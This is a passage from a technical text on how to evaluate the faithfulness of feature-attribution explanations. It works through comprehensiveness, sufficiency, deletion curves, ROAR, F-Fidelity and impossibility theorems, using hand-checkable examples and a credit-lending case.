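A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it weakens the prediction, and low sufficiency, because it nearly reproduces the prediction on its own. To test an attribution, the tester takes its k highest-scoring features as R. The tester must fix k in advance, since a rationale that contains every word has a perfect sufficiency of zero. DeYoung and colleagues also average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

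Shanklin and colleagues keep the sign of the change in these formulas, as above, while Subhash and colleagues take its absolute value. At (1, −1.5), the running function's output is 0.5. Removing x₁ lowers it to 0, and removing x₂ raises it to 2. x₁ therefore has the better comprehensiveness when the sign is kept (0.5 against −1.5), but x₂ has the better one when absolute values are used (1.5 against 0.5).

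*Deletion and insertion curves*, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko in 2018, remove the need to choose a single k. The deletion test sets pixels to zero, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures the area under the curve of the class score, where a small area is good. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order, and a large area is good. At (1,1), deleting x₁ and then x₂ gives the running function outputs of 3, 0 and 0, an area of 0.75 if the horizontal axis has length 1. The opposite order gives 3, 2 and 0, an area of 1.75. A related measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the fall in output over the first L steps. Samek and colleagues, who introduced it, replaced nine-by-nine blocks of pixels with random values.

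*PGI* and *PGU* stand for the prediction gap on important and on unimportant features. Agarwal and colleagues introduced them in 2022 in OpenXAI, a benchmark for explanation methods:

PGIₖ = E| f(x) − f(x′) |, where x′ adds normal noise to the k highest-ranked features,

and PGUₖ is the same quantity with the noise on all the other features. A high PGI and a low PGU are good, and the reported figure is the area under each as k varies. Because of the absolute value, the way one ranks the features matters. For x₁ − 5x₂, the correct per-unit scores are 1 and −5. Ranking by signed score puts x₁ first, and the correct attribution then has a low PGI, because noise in x₂ moves the output five times as much. Ranking by the size of the scores avoids this.

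The gradient, occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all rank x₁ first at (1,1), so they tie on all of these tests except infidelity. With two features and k = 1, comprehensiveness and sufficiency cannot disagree, because removing x₁ gives the same input as keeping only x₂. They can disagree once there are three features.

Subhash and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as a check for false positives (unimportant features in the explanation) and sufficiency as a check for false negatives (important features missing from it), but this is only loosely true. Comprehensiveness doesn't change when a rationale includes an extra word that the model ignores, so a false positive lowers the score only if it takes the place of a useful word. And if either of two words is enough for the prediction, removing just one changes nothing, so including that word alone doesn't raise comprehensiveness,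 even though the model can rely on it.

### Same explanation, same prediction

The tests so far alter one input. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, instead compare inputs that share an explanation. Suppose a classifier labels a landscape photograph "savannah" with the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency requires other photographs with that explanation to get the same label. Sufficiency requires the label for every photograph that contains a zebra, including one whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree". If e(x) is the explanation of x, and x′ comes from the inputs that occur in use,

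consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) ), and

sufficiency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ ).

Averaging over x gives a figure for the whole system. This sufficiency has little in common with the SUFF formula except the name.

Both quantities depend on the data. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that an explanation of an animal classifier can safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. They consider only consistency for feature attributions, since a list of scores usually does not indicate which other inputs it applies to.

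Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent because its scores sum to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same scores must have the same output. The gradient alone is not consistent. The running function has the gradient (4, 1) at both (1,1) and (−1,−1), but its output is 3 at the first point and −3 at the second. If a bank approved everyone with a positive output, two applicants could get identical explanations and opposite decisions. Dasgupta and colleagues note that the gradient determines a function only up to a constant, which the explanation must also supply. Adding the intercept of the linear approximation is not always enough. At (1,0) and (−1,0), the running function has the same gradient, (2, 1), and the same intercept, 0, but its output is 2 at the first point and −2 at the second.

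But perfect consistency is a weak guarantee. Any attribution that satisfies completeness against a fixed baseline is perfectly consistent, even one that always assigns the entire difference in output to the first feature. Explanations that are unique to each input are also perfectly consistent, because no two inputs share one. Dasgupta and colleagues show that one cannot verify faithfulness from samples unless the explanations compress the inputs, so that the same explanation recurs.

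### Three choices in every test

To locate the source of the disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues write each test that alters a single input in the same form:

Faith(e; x) = A[ ℓ( f(x), f(x′) ) ], with x′ drawn from ν.

These are the three choices they found in infidelity. ν supplies the altered inputs, ℓ scores the output for each, and A combines the scores, usually by taking their mean. Either ν or ℓ must depend on the explanation e. The tester may not query the model further when choosing x′, and a better score on one comparison may never lower the combined score. A rewritten test counts as equivalent to the original only if it ranks every pair of explanations the same way. The table lists the eight tests that Shanklin and colleagues rewrite, with signs chosen so that higher is always better.

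| Test | Altered input x′ | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x − I, for random perturbations I | −(predicted fall − actual fall)² | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random set of n features removed | Actual fall, paired with the sum of the removed scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | f(x) − f(x′) | Mean |
| AOPC | Top k features randomised, for several k | f(x) − f(x′) | Mean |
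| PGI | Noise on the top k features, for several k | Size of f(x) − f(x′) | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | f(x′) − f(x) | Mean |
| Insertion | Top k features restored, for several k | f(x′) | Mean |
| PGU | Noise on all but the top k, for several k | −(size of f(x) − f(x′)) | Mean |

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation assess the attribution scores themselves, which have to match or track what the model does. The other six tests use the explanation only to determine which inputs to compare, so two attributions that select the same features in the same order get identical results, however wrong one of them is about how much each feature contributes. Some of the six differ in a single choice. Comprehensiveness and AOPC apply the same assessment to different inputs. PGI and PGU add noise to complementary sets of features and reward opposite responses.

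Shanklin and colleagues' framework excludes tests that change the model as well as the input. It also does not seem to cover consistency as Dasgupta and colleagues define it, since finding the inputs that share an attribution requires running the model on them.

### A reversal to check by hand

Shanklin and colleagues use a model with four binary features to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all contradict one another. With all four features on, the model outputs 20. Switching off only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the output to 8, 17, 18 or 19, respectively. With only two features on, the relevant outputs are 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4.

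We compare three attributions of the output 20, using k = 2 for the rationales and measuring infidelity by switching off one feature at a time, each equally often.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| B = (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
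| C = (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

Attribution A scores each feature by the exact effect of removing it alone, so its infidelity is zero, but it ranks last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. B ranks best on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness. The tests disagree even though the model is well behaved, in that switching a feature on never lowers its output.

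Interactions between features cause the reversal. Removing feature 3 lowers the output by 2 and removing feature 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19, where A's scores predict 3. If the perturbations for infidelity had removed pairs of features, A would not have scored perfectly, so that part of the disagreement is about which inputs to compare. The disagreement over B and C remains even for pairs, because the features whose removal lowers the output most are not the ones that give the highest output when kept alone.

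### One requirement, several, or one badly measured

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three explanations for such disagreements: researchers may have competing ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share one idea but define it precisely in different ways for different uses, or they may agree on a precise quantity but measure it with different errors.

They favour the second explanation, and call faithfulness a common but incompletely specified requirement. An explanation can be accurate only relative to a specific statement about the model, and a list of scores or words does not include that statement. "The model relied on these words" might mean that the words were necessary for the prediction, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough for it, which sufficiency tests. The purpose of the explanation has to determine which meaning a reader should take away, because the general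 requirement of accuracy does not.

The third explanation, measurement error, cannot account for the tests' disagreement in the four-feature example. The model's outputs there are exact, no sampling is involved, and every altered input is legitimate.

The case against the first explanation, that the tests rest on rival ideas of faithfulness, is weaker. Shanklin and colleagues argue that all eight tests share a standard of accuracy, because each compares an explanation with the model's outputs at x and at altered inputs. But they admitted only tests that do this to the framework. Someone who thinks faithfulness concerns the model's internal computation would reject that standard, and none of the eight tests examines internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability checks from psychometrics in 2020 and found that such metrics do not measure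 the same notion of fidelity. The choice between calling comprehensiveness and sufficiency two properties or two versions of one property then seems largely a matter of wording. Either way, a test report needs to state which claim about the model it tested.

Their case study of lenders' adverse action notices shows how far a purpose can settle the matter. The procedure comes from Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. They group an applicant's features into factors such as credit history. They then use Shapley values to divide the difference between her score and that of an approved reference profile, and name the k factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this picks the notice N with the highest value of

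Corr( s(x) − s(x without D), share of N's factors that are in D ),

where s is the log odds of default and the Shapley kernel gives the probability of replacing each group of factors D with reference values.

Nair and colleagues' illustration has a reference applicant at a favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. But the official interpretation of the rule lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method, and the notices are meant to teach people where they fell short. Both considerations favour a reference close to the line between refusal and approval, which the procedure permits.

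The Shapley value's treatment of interactions is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) together add 4 to the log odds but add nothing separately, while delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives 2 each to history and utilisation, so a notice that lists the two largest contributions includes only delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting utilisation alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the utilisation figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

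The two tests for rationales disagree on the same case. Keeping only delinquency and inquiries retains 5.5 of the total 9.5, more than any other pair, so the notice is the best possible on sufficiency. Naming utilisation and delinquency would be better on comprehensiveness, since correcting both lowers the log odds by 7 rather than 5.5. Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that single corrections should decide the matter. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would get any credit. They also think the regulation does not settle how to rank joint effects.

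### Can one attribution be best on every test?

Two tests can disagree about B and C and still agree that some other attribution is best. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) claim in *DeepFaith* that ten tests, including faithfulness correlation, infidelity, deletion and insertion, share such an optimum. Once the assumptions are clear, this claim is compatible with two facts that seem to contradict it. In the four-feature example, A is the only attribution with zero infidelity but is not the best on sufficiency, and different perturbation distributions give infidelity different minimisers.

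Let Δ(I) be the size of the change in output when one removes the set of features I. Guo and colleagues suppose that there are scores s* that maximise

Corr( (Σ sⱼ over j in Iᵢ), Δ(Iᵢ) ), taken over i = 1, …, N,

for every input and every list of sets I₁, …, I_N. They then show that s* is optimal on four tests that use the scores, and that ranking features by s* is optimal on six tests that use only the order.

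The theorem depends on three assumptions. First, "infidelity" is a correlation over uniformly drawn sets of features, with no squared error and no perturbation distribution that the user chooses. This removes much of what made its minimisers differ. Second, every test removes features in the same way, although the original deletion test sets pixels to zero and the original insertion test starts from a blurred image. Third, s* has to exist, and nothing in the theorem suggests that it does.

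For the four-feature model, s* does not exist. With only two sets in a list, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, so the scores must put any two sets in the order of their effects. The single removals then require s₁ > s₂ > s₃ > s₄, so s₁ + s₂ > s₃ + s₄. But removing features 3 and 4 lowers the output by 19, and removing features 1 and 2 lowers it by only 14, which requires the contradictory s₃ + s₄ > s₁ + s₂.

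The running function fails as well. Removing x₁ lowers its output by 3, removing x₂ lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 3. Only scores that give x₂ zero correlate perfectly with these three drops. But x₂ needs a positive score on a list that compares removing x₂ with removing nothing, so no scores correlate perfectly with both lists.

More generally, take two features i and j with different separate effects, and suppose that removing more features never makes the effect smaller. A perfect Pearson correlation over {i}, {j} and {i, j} requires scores proportional to Δᵢⱼ − Δⱼ and Δᵢⱼ − Δᵢ. Over the empty set, {i} and {j}, it requires scores proportional to Δᵢ and Δⱼ. The same scores can meet both requirements only if Δᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ, meaning the two features do not interact. If the effects of all features add up in this way, infidelity also has the same minimiser for every removal distribution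 that tests the features separately.

A rank correlation is easier to maximize. If removing both features of the running function lowered the output by 3.5 instead of 3, any scores with x₁ above x₂ and x₂ above zero would be optimal on every list. The tests would then share an optimum, but it would not determine the scores, since (4, 1) and (5/2, 1/2) would both attain it. So the ten tests share an optimum if the model's effects are additive or if the tests check only an order that the scores can reproduce. Neither condition held for the models behind the reversals above.

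Guo and colleagues cannot compute s* directly, so they train a neural network to approximate it. They generate explanations with existing methods, discard those that score poorly on any of the ten tests, and train the network first to imitate the rest and then to maximise the correlation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, covering images, text and tables, the network had the best average rank over the ten tests in ten cases and tied for best in the other two.

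These results do not show that the network found attributions that are best on all ten tests. Such attributions would have an average rank of 1, but the network's average rank ranged from 1.8 to 4.4. For one of the classifiers on ImageNet photographs, its faithfulness correlation was 0.026. The comparison also favored the network, because the tests used to rank the methods had already been used to select its training data. LIME and Kernel SHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values, had only ten samples per explanation, which is very few for an image.

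### Inputs that the model has never seen

Removal often produces an input unlike anything in the training data, with numerical features as well as images. As a result, two models that agree on all natural data can get different test results. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. The functions 2x₁ + x₁²x₂ and 2x₁ + x₁³ then agree on every input that occurs, but removing x₂ at (1,1) lowers the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

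Whether this is an error depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what a function computes can accept both answers, because the functions differ at (1,0), but neither answer says much about how a model treats the applications it will receive. Researchers interested in the second question have changed the model, how features are removed, or both.

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019. It removes from the training data the features that an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left and measures how far accuracy falls. Because of the retraining, the altered inputs are familiar to the new model. But as *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) explains, the pattern of removals can itself reveal the class. For example, a blacked-out area in the shape of a zebra still identifies a zebra. ROAR also requires training a new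 model for each explanation method. And the new model can learn to use features that the original ignored, so ROAR measures how much information remains in the data more than what the original model relied on.

*Fine-tuning on random masks.* F-Fidelity uses one fine-tuned model for all explanation methods. Zheng and colleagues continue training the model on inputs with up to a fraction β of their features removed at random, so the masks carry no information about any explanation. To test an explanation of size s on an input with d features, they remove a random selection of at most

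min( α·s, β·d )

of its top s features, where α is a fraction that the tester chooses. The limit β·d keeps the altered inputs within the amount of removal that the model has practised. The result is the fall in accuracy. A second version removes low-ranked features instead.

To check the tests, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from an established method and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each with noise. More noise should make an explanation worse, so they knew the right order in advance. The table gives their results on two image datasets for tests that remove the top features. By their convention, −1 means the test ranked the six versions correctly and 1 means it reversed the order. R-Fidelity is an earlier method that removes a random part of the explanation without fine-tuning.

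| Dataset and source of explanations | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM (a method that draws coarse heat maps from a network's last layers) on CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR ranked the noisier explanations above the better ones. Retention tests, which remove the low-ranked features, got the order right in all four rows. F-Fidelity brought the removal and retention results into much closer agreement. Measurement error therefore explains some of the disagreements between tests, although it cannot explain the four-feature example.

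How badly these tests misorder explanations depends on the data. On sensor readings from a boiler, retention was the harder test. The correlation between its ranking of the explanations and the correct ranking, where 1 is perfect, was 0.22 for plain removal of the low-ranked features, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. On film-review sentences with a small recurrent network, even the plain tests ranked the explanations correctly.

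Zheng and colleagues also use the method to estimate how many features an explanation should contain. They prove that if features fall into tiers of influence and the explanation ranks them correctly, the expected result rises with s until s reaches the size of the top tier. Beyond that size, once s is large enough for the limit β·d to apply, the result falls because the method removes the same number of features from a larger group that includes more weak ones.

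F-Fidelity still evaluates explanations of one model by the behaviour of another. Its fine-tuned model is closer to the original than ROAR's, but fine-tuning on masks trains it to handle missing features, which may change the feature reliance that the test is meant to measure. The experiment with noise is also easy. Users need a test that can compare two serious methods, and one that can distinguish an explanation from a half-random copy may not be able to do that.

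If a model is trained with missing features from the start, explaining it requires no substitute. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies this reasoning in its definition of faithfulness, which requires the scores to predict the effect of each intervention in a stated family to within a tolerance ξ, after training that covered the altered inputs. Guide Labs, the company behind the paper, trains its model Steerling-8B to reconstruct text in which a mask replaces a random share of the words, from none to all. The mask therefore serves as a baseline already seen in training, and a word's score is the fall in the output when the mask replaces it.

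A bank with an existing model would have to retrain or fine-tune it to meet this definition. Training on masked inputs also affects what the scores mean. If a model has learned to infer missing words from their neighbours, its output may barely change when a word implied by the rest of the sentence is removed, so that word will get a low score even if the model uses it when it is present.

Training on the altered inputs also does not make the effects of several removals add up. If the function in the running example had been trained on every combination of missing features, the occlusion scores (3, 1) would meet the definition with ξ = 0 for single removals. Once the family includes the joint removal, the interaction keeps ξ at 1/3 or more for any scores, and more training on masked inputs would not lower this bound unless it changed the function.

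## What the axioms fail to guarantee about the model

The tests in the previous sections check an attribution against a known model, but people who read attributions usually have to infer the model's behavior from the scores. The axioms help little with this, because two models can receive the same attribution from a method that satisfies completeness and linearity, yet respond in opposite ways to the same change in the input.

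### Two models with the same scores

Take the running function f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁²x₂ and add a hump for each feature:

g(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, x₂) + 8x₁(1 − x₁) + 2x₂(1 − x₂).

Each added term is zero when its feature is 0 or 1, so f and g have the same output at all four on/off combinations. Occlusion and the Shapley value depend only on these outputs, so they give both models the same attributions. Integrated gradients does too, because the slopes of the added terms, 8 − 16x₁ and 2 − 4x₂, average to zero along the path from the baseline (0,0) to the input (1,1).

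| At (1,1), baseline (0,0) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (8/3, 1/3) | (8/3, 1/3) |
| Shapley value | (5/2, 1/2) | (5/2, 1/2) |
| Gradient | (4, 1) | (−4, −1) |
| Output at (1.1, 1) | 3.41 | 2.53 |
| Output at (1.3, 1) | 4.29 | 1.17 |

The difference between the models' outputs grows with the step size, unlike the microscopic ripple that affected the gradient earlier. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score at least 3.4 and refuses one at (1,1). The bank could send her the same explanation under either model, even though the change she needs to make is different. Under f, she should raise x₁ to 1.1. Under g, raising x₁ would lower her score, and she should reduce it to 0.85, which gives 3.44.

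Any attribution method that satisfies the dummy, completeness and linearity axioms must give the same scores to some models with different slopes at the input. Let r be any function of a single feature i that has the same value at the input and at the baseline, r(xᵢ) = r(x′ᵢ). For r, the dummy axiom gives every other feature a score of zero, so by completeness feature i scores r(xᵢ) − r(x′ᵢ) = 0. By linearity, f + r then has the same scores as f, even though the slope of r at xᵢ can be any number.

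All three axioms are needed. For two features, the rule

φ₁ = ∂f/∂x₁, φ₂ = f(x) − f(x′) − ∂f/∂x₁

is complete and linear, and it separates the two models easily, with (4, −1) for f and (−4, 7) for g. But it breaks the dummy axiom, since x₂ has to absorb whatever is left over even if the model ignores it.

### Guessing what a model does

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general theorem of this kind. For a moderately rich class of models, complete and linear methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP can fail to improve on random guessing about how a model behaves. (SHAP measures completeness from the model's average output. The argument above still works for the version that averages absent features independently of the present ones, if r(xᵢ) equals the average of r.)

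They treat the inference as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in x₁ raises or lowers the output. A test takes the attribution and returns "raises" with some probability and "lowers" otherwise. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of returning "raises" over all models in the class where the increase raises the output. Its specificity is its lowest probability of returning "lowers" over all models in the class where the increase lowers the output. Ignoring the attribution and guessing "raises" with probability p gives a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which sum to 1.

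No test based on these attributions can do better if the class contains both f and g. The two models have the same scores, so the test answers "raises" with the same probability q for both. The output of f does rise, so the sensitivity is at most q. The output of g falls, so the specificity is at most 1 − q. Therefore

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A class is rich enough for this argument if it contains such a pair. Linear models do not, since dividing each contribution score by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the slope. Cubic polynomials do, because f and g are both cubic. Neural networks easily qualify, as Bilodeau and colleagues point out. Adding the two units

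8·max(0, x₁) − 16·max(0, x₁ − 1/2)

to any network lowers its slope at x₁ = 1 by 8 and leaves its scores against a zero baseline unchanged.

The theorem also covers two common uses of attributions, which are advising someone how to change a decision and detecting a model's reliance on features it should not use. For example, in the model 2x₁ + 20x₂(1 − x₂), x₂ receives a score of zero at (1,1), but raising x₂ to 1.1 lowers the output by 2.2, so an auditor would be wrong to conclude from the zero that the model ignores x₂.

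Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case measures, so a single awkward pair of models is enough to give a poor result. Trained models may behave much better than g, depending on how much a model's slope changes between the baseline and the input. For a rough estimate, suppose that a feature's effect is a random smooth curve drawn from a Gaussian process, a standard probability model for such curves. Its length scale is the distance over which the curve typically changes. If the length scale is twice the feature's distance from the baseline, the sign of the per-unit score matches the sign of the slope 86% of the time. The figure is 74% if the two are equal, 57% if the length scale is half the distance, and 50% if it is a quarter.

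The reply is partly right, because attributions can be good evidence about local behaviour if the model is smooth enough. But a reader cannot tell from the scores whether it is. Averaging over models does not help if f and g are equally likely beforehand, because they share the same attribution, so each still has probability one half after the reader sees it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly. They conclude that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods.

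One extra evaluation, at (1.1, 1), distinguishes f from g. For a model with 20 features, 21 evaluations are enough to measure how a chosen increase in each feature changes the output, while an exact Shapley value requires the output for all 1,048,576 subsets of features. For any model, 185 random nearby changes are enough to estimate the share that raise the output to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence.

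But direct queries require a specific question and access to the model, which a refused applicant doesn't have. An auditor of a model with 500 features and no particular suspicion may still want to use an attribution to choose which features to examine, which is reasonable as long as she then tests those features on the model.

### Completeness against weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found an earlier conflict, in piecewise-linear models. These include networks built from units that output max(0, z). Such a model divides the inputs into regions, and in region k its output is

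f(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ.

They call an attribution *weakly dependent* on the input if its scores are constant within each region and depend only on that region's wₖ and bₖ. The gradient has this property because it equals wₖ. Their completeness axiom is looser than the usual one because it requires only that some function, not necessarily a sum, recovers f(x) from the scores and x. A second version requires that some function recovers f(x) − f(x′) from the input, the baseline and the scores at both.

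No attribution can satisfy both requirements for piecewise-linear models in general. With d features, a region has d weights and one constant, but an attribution has only d scores, so some different combinations of weights and constant must share the same scores. Completeness would then require these combinations to give the same output throughout the region, which is impossible because they define different linear functions.

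The counting step works only if the scores vary continuously with the weights and the constant, which the proof does not state. Otherwise, a method could interleave the digits of two numbers into a single score from which both could be recovered. No sensible attribution method does this, so the omission matters little.

The usual form of completeness gives a proof without the gap. If the per-unit scores s are constant within a region, then

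s·(x − x′) = wₖ·x + bₖ − f(x′)

has to hold for every x in that region. Both sides must change at the same rate, so s = wₖ, and this leaves bₖ = f(x′) − wₖ·x′. In other words, the region's linear formula must also give the right output at the baseline. It does so for linear models, for inputs in the same region as the baseline, and for networks without constant terms if the baseline is zero. Srinivas and Fleuret list much the same exceptions.

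No constant per-unit score s can account for the output of 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at every x, measured from baseline 0. The output stays at 1 beyond x = 1, so s would have to satisfy both 2s = 1 at x = 2 and 4s = 1 at x = 4.

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a different function, which equals x₁ + 3x₂ when neither feature exceeds 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). All three points are in the region where the function's slope in x₁ is three times its slope in x₂, yet x₂ scores higher than x₁ at the first point, the same at the second and lower at the third.

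This example shows that integrated gradients can violate weak dependence even where multiplying the gradient by the input satisfies both properties, so the conflict is avoidable here. None of the example's regions has a constant term, which places it under the paper's exceptions. The gradient is (3, 1) throughout the upper region, and multiplying it by the input at (1.5, 1.5) gives (4.5, 1.5), which sums to the correct output of 6. The integrated gradients scores are also less strange than they look, because they count contributions along the whole path from the baseline, and x₂ contributed more along the path to (1.5, 1.5).

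The authors' way out is to score the network's constants as well as its features. For a network of max(0, z) units with constants b,

f(x) = ∇ₓf·x + ∇_b f·b.

The two sets of terms, called *full-gradients*, together satisfy both weak dependence and completeness. For 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, they assign the whole output to the leading constant 1 and nothing to x. This describes the network accurately, but an applicant couldn't act on it, because no change to her application alters a constant inside the model. To make a picture, the method has to assign the constants' scores to pixels, and the result accounts for the output only approximately.

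### Interpretable, efficient and consistent

A list of scores also defines a simple function, which predicts the output for each set of features that remain. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, study explanations in this form. They give three definitions:

- An explanation e is *interpretable* if it belongs to a chosen set G of functions that people can understand.
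- It is *efficient* at x if e(x) = f(x). For a list of scores plus the baseline output, this is completeness.
- An explanation method is *consistent* for f if it returns the same function e for every x.

Here x ranges over versions of one input with some features removed. Consistency is therefore unrelated to Lundberg and Lee's axiom of the same name and to whether two applicants receive similar explanations.

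Their example is a system that recommends four units of insulin and gives test results A, B and C weights of 1, 1 and 2. A doctor asks what it would recommend without C. From these weights, the doctor would expect two units, but the system recommends three and now gives A and B a weight of 1.5 each. Both explanations are efficient, but they are not consistent.

The *impossible trinity* theorem shows that if some models lie outside G, the set of interpretable functions, then no method can be interpretable, consistent and efficient for every model. A consistent method explains a model f with a single function e. If e is efficient for every input x, then e equals f, so f was already interpretable. The theorem comes close to restating its assumption, and it does not specify which functions belong in G.

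The positive part of the paper is more useful. Let zᵢ be 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The running function's outputs are then 0, 2, 0 and 3 for neither feature, x₁ alone, x₂ alone and both. The Shapley explanation (5/2)z₁ + (1/2)z₂ is exact for neither and for both, but off by 1/2 for each feature alone. The linear function with the smallest mean squared error over the four cases is

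e = −1/4 + (5/2)z₁ + (1/2)z₂,

which is off by 1/4 in every case. Zhang and colleagues call such a function *truthful*: it captures everything about f that a linear function can express, and its error consists entirely of the interaction. More exactly, they define the truthful gap as the explanation's mean squared error minus the lowest that the readable functions allow. The gap is zero for e and 1/16 for the Shapley explanation. With two features, the slopes happen to be the same.

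If G also allows products of two features, the conflict disappears, because 2z₁ + z₁z₂ is exact in all four cases. As with Faith-Shap's group scores, the added terms make the explanation longer, and at some point it becomes too long to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues also allow several explanations, each for its own group of cases. They use the triangle inequality to prove that the total error plus the total distance of the explanations from their average is at least the error of that average. The explanations can therefore have a lower total error than their average only if they differ from one another. Their methods, which fit polynomials to the model's outputs, reduced the error by a factor of up to 31.8 compared with alternatives on data such as film reviews and photographs. Some advantage was expected, because they designed the methods to minimise this error.

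### How much an explanation reveals

The pair f and g shows that an attribution can leave one question open. Günther and colleagues ask whether it settles anything at all. They call an explanation *non-trivial* if it rules out at least one model that fits the output at x, and *informative* only if the models that remain also form a less complex class. They measure how well a class F can fit random labels by its Rademacher complexity,

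Rₙ(F) = E[ the largest value of (1/n) Σₖ σₖ f(tₖ) over all f in F ],

where t₁, …, tₙ are random inputs and each σₖ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

For example, suppose there is one feature, n = 1, t is uniform between −1 and 1, and the user knows that f(0) = 0. If she also knows that f is linear with a slope between −1 and 1, the best match to a random label at t is |t|, which averages 1/2. Learning the gradient at zero leaves a single function, whose average match to random labels is 0. The complexity falls from 1/2 to 0, so the gradient is informative. If instead f could be any differentiable function with values between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 both before and after she learns the gradient, because a function can have any slope at zero and still reach either label at any other t.

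The distinction between non-trivial and informative attributions matters for decision trees. A tree's output is constant within each region, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Observing a zero gradient at x is non-trivial because it rules out trees with a boundary exactly at x, but it is not informative, since the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as before.

Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation informative. Günther and colleagues give the extreme example of an explanation that only repeats the model's output, f(x). This explanation depends on the model and contains no error, but it tells the user nothing new because they already had f(x).

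SHAP covers much more of the input space than the gradient does, but Günther and colleagues prove that it is still not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. In the most common version of SHAP, the scores at x depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. If the features vary continuously, a random sample will almost never contain such an input. A tree can therefore fit any labels on the sample and use very thin regions elsewhere to produce the required SHAP scores.

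The same is true of sums of one-feature trees. This is more surprising because SHAP's scores for such models are exactly right, yet they still give no information, in this sense, about the rest of the model. For a single tree with a fixed depth limit, SHAP becomes informative once n is large enough.

These proofs assume that the data have a density, which excludes features with only a few possible values. Bank records contain many such features, such as the number of missed payments. Two applicants can have the same number, so the argument for deep trees does not carry over to such data without further work.

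An explanation that is not informative under Günther and colleagues' definition can still be useful to some people. They conclude that users can deduce nothing tangible from an explanation unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable, and they doubt that current methods suit the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Their definition supports this conclusion for users who want to learn about the model's behaviour on new data, but not for every user. Suppose a bank truthfully tells an applicant that she would have been approved with $5,000 more income. They also show that an example like this is not informative for large classes of models, because it fixes the decision at a single point. The applicant can still find it useful, since that point may be the only one she cares about.

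They anticipate a similar objection, that local explanations should only account for one decision. They answer that explanation methods also examine the model at other inputs, so an explanation necessarily restricts which models could have produced it. That is true, but it does not show that the restriction is valuable only if it lowers the Rademacher complexity.

*What extra knowledge buys.* Their positive results require assumptions about the model, and for integrated gradients it is possible to calculate how strong an assumption must be. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance along the line from x′ to x. The per-unit score from integrated gradients is the average derivative along that line. At a fraction α of the way, the derivative differs from its value at x by at most L(1 − α)‖x − x′‖, so

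| per-unit score − ∂f/∂xᵢ at x | ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ / 2.

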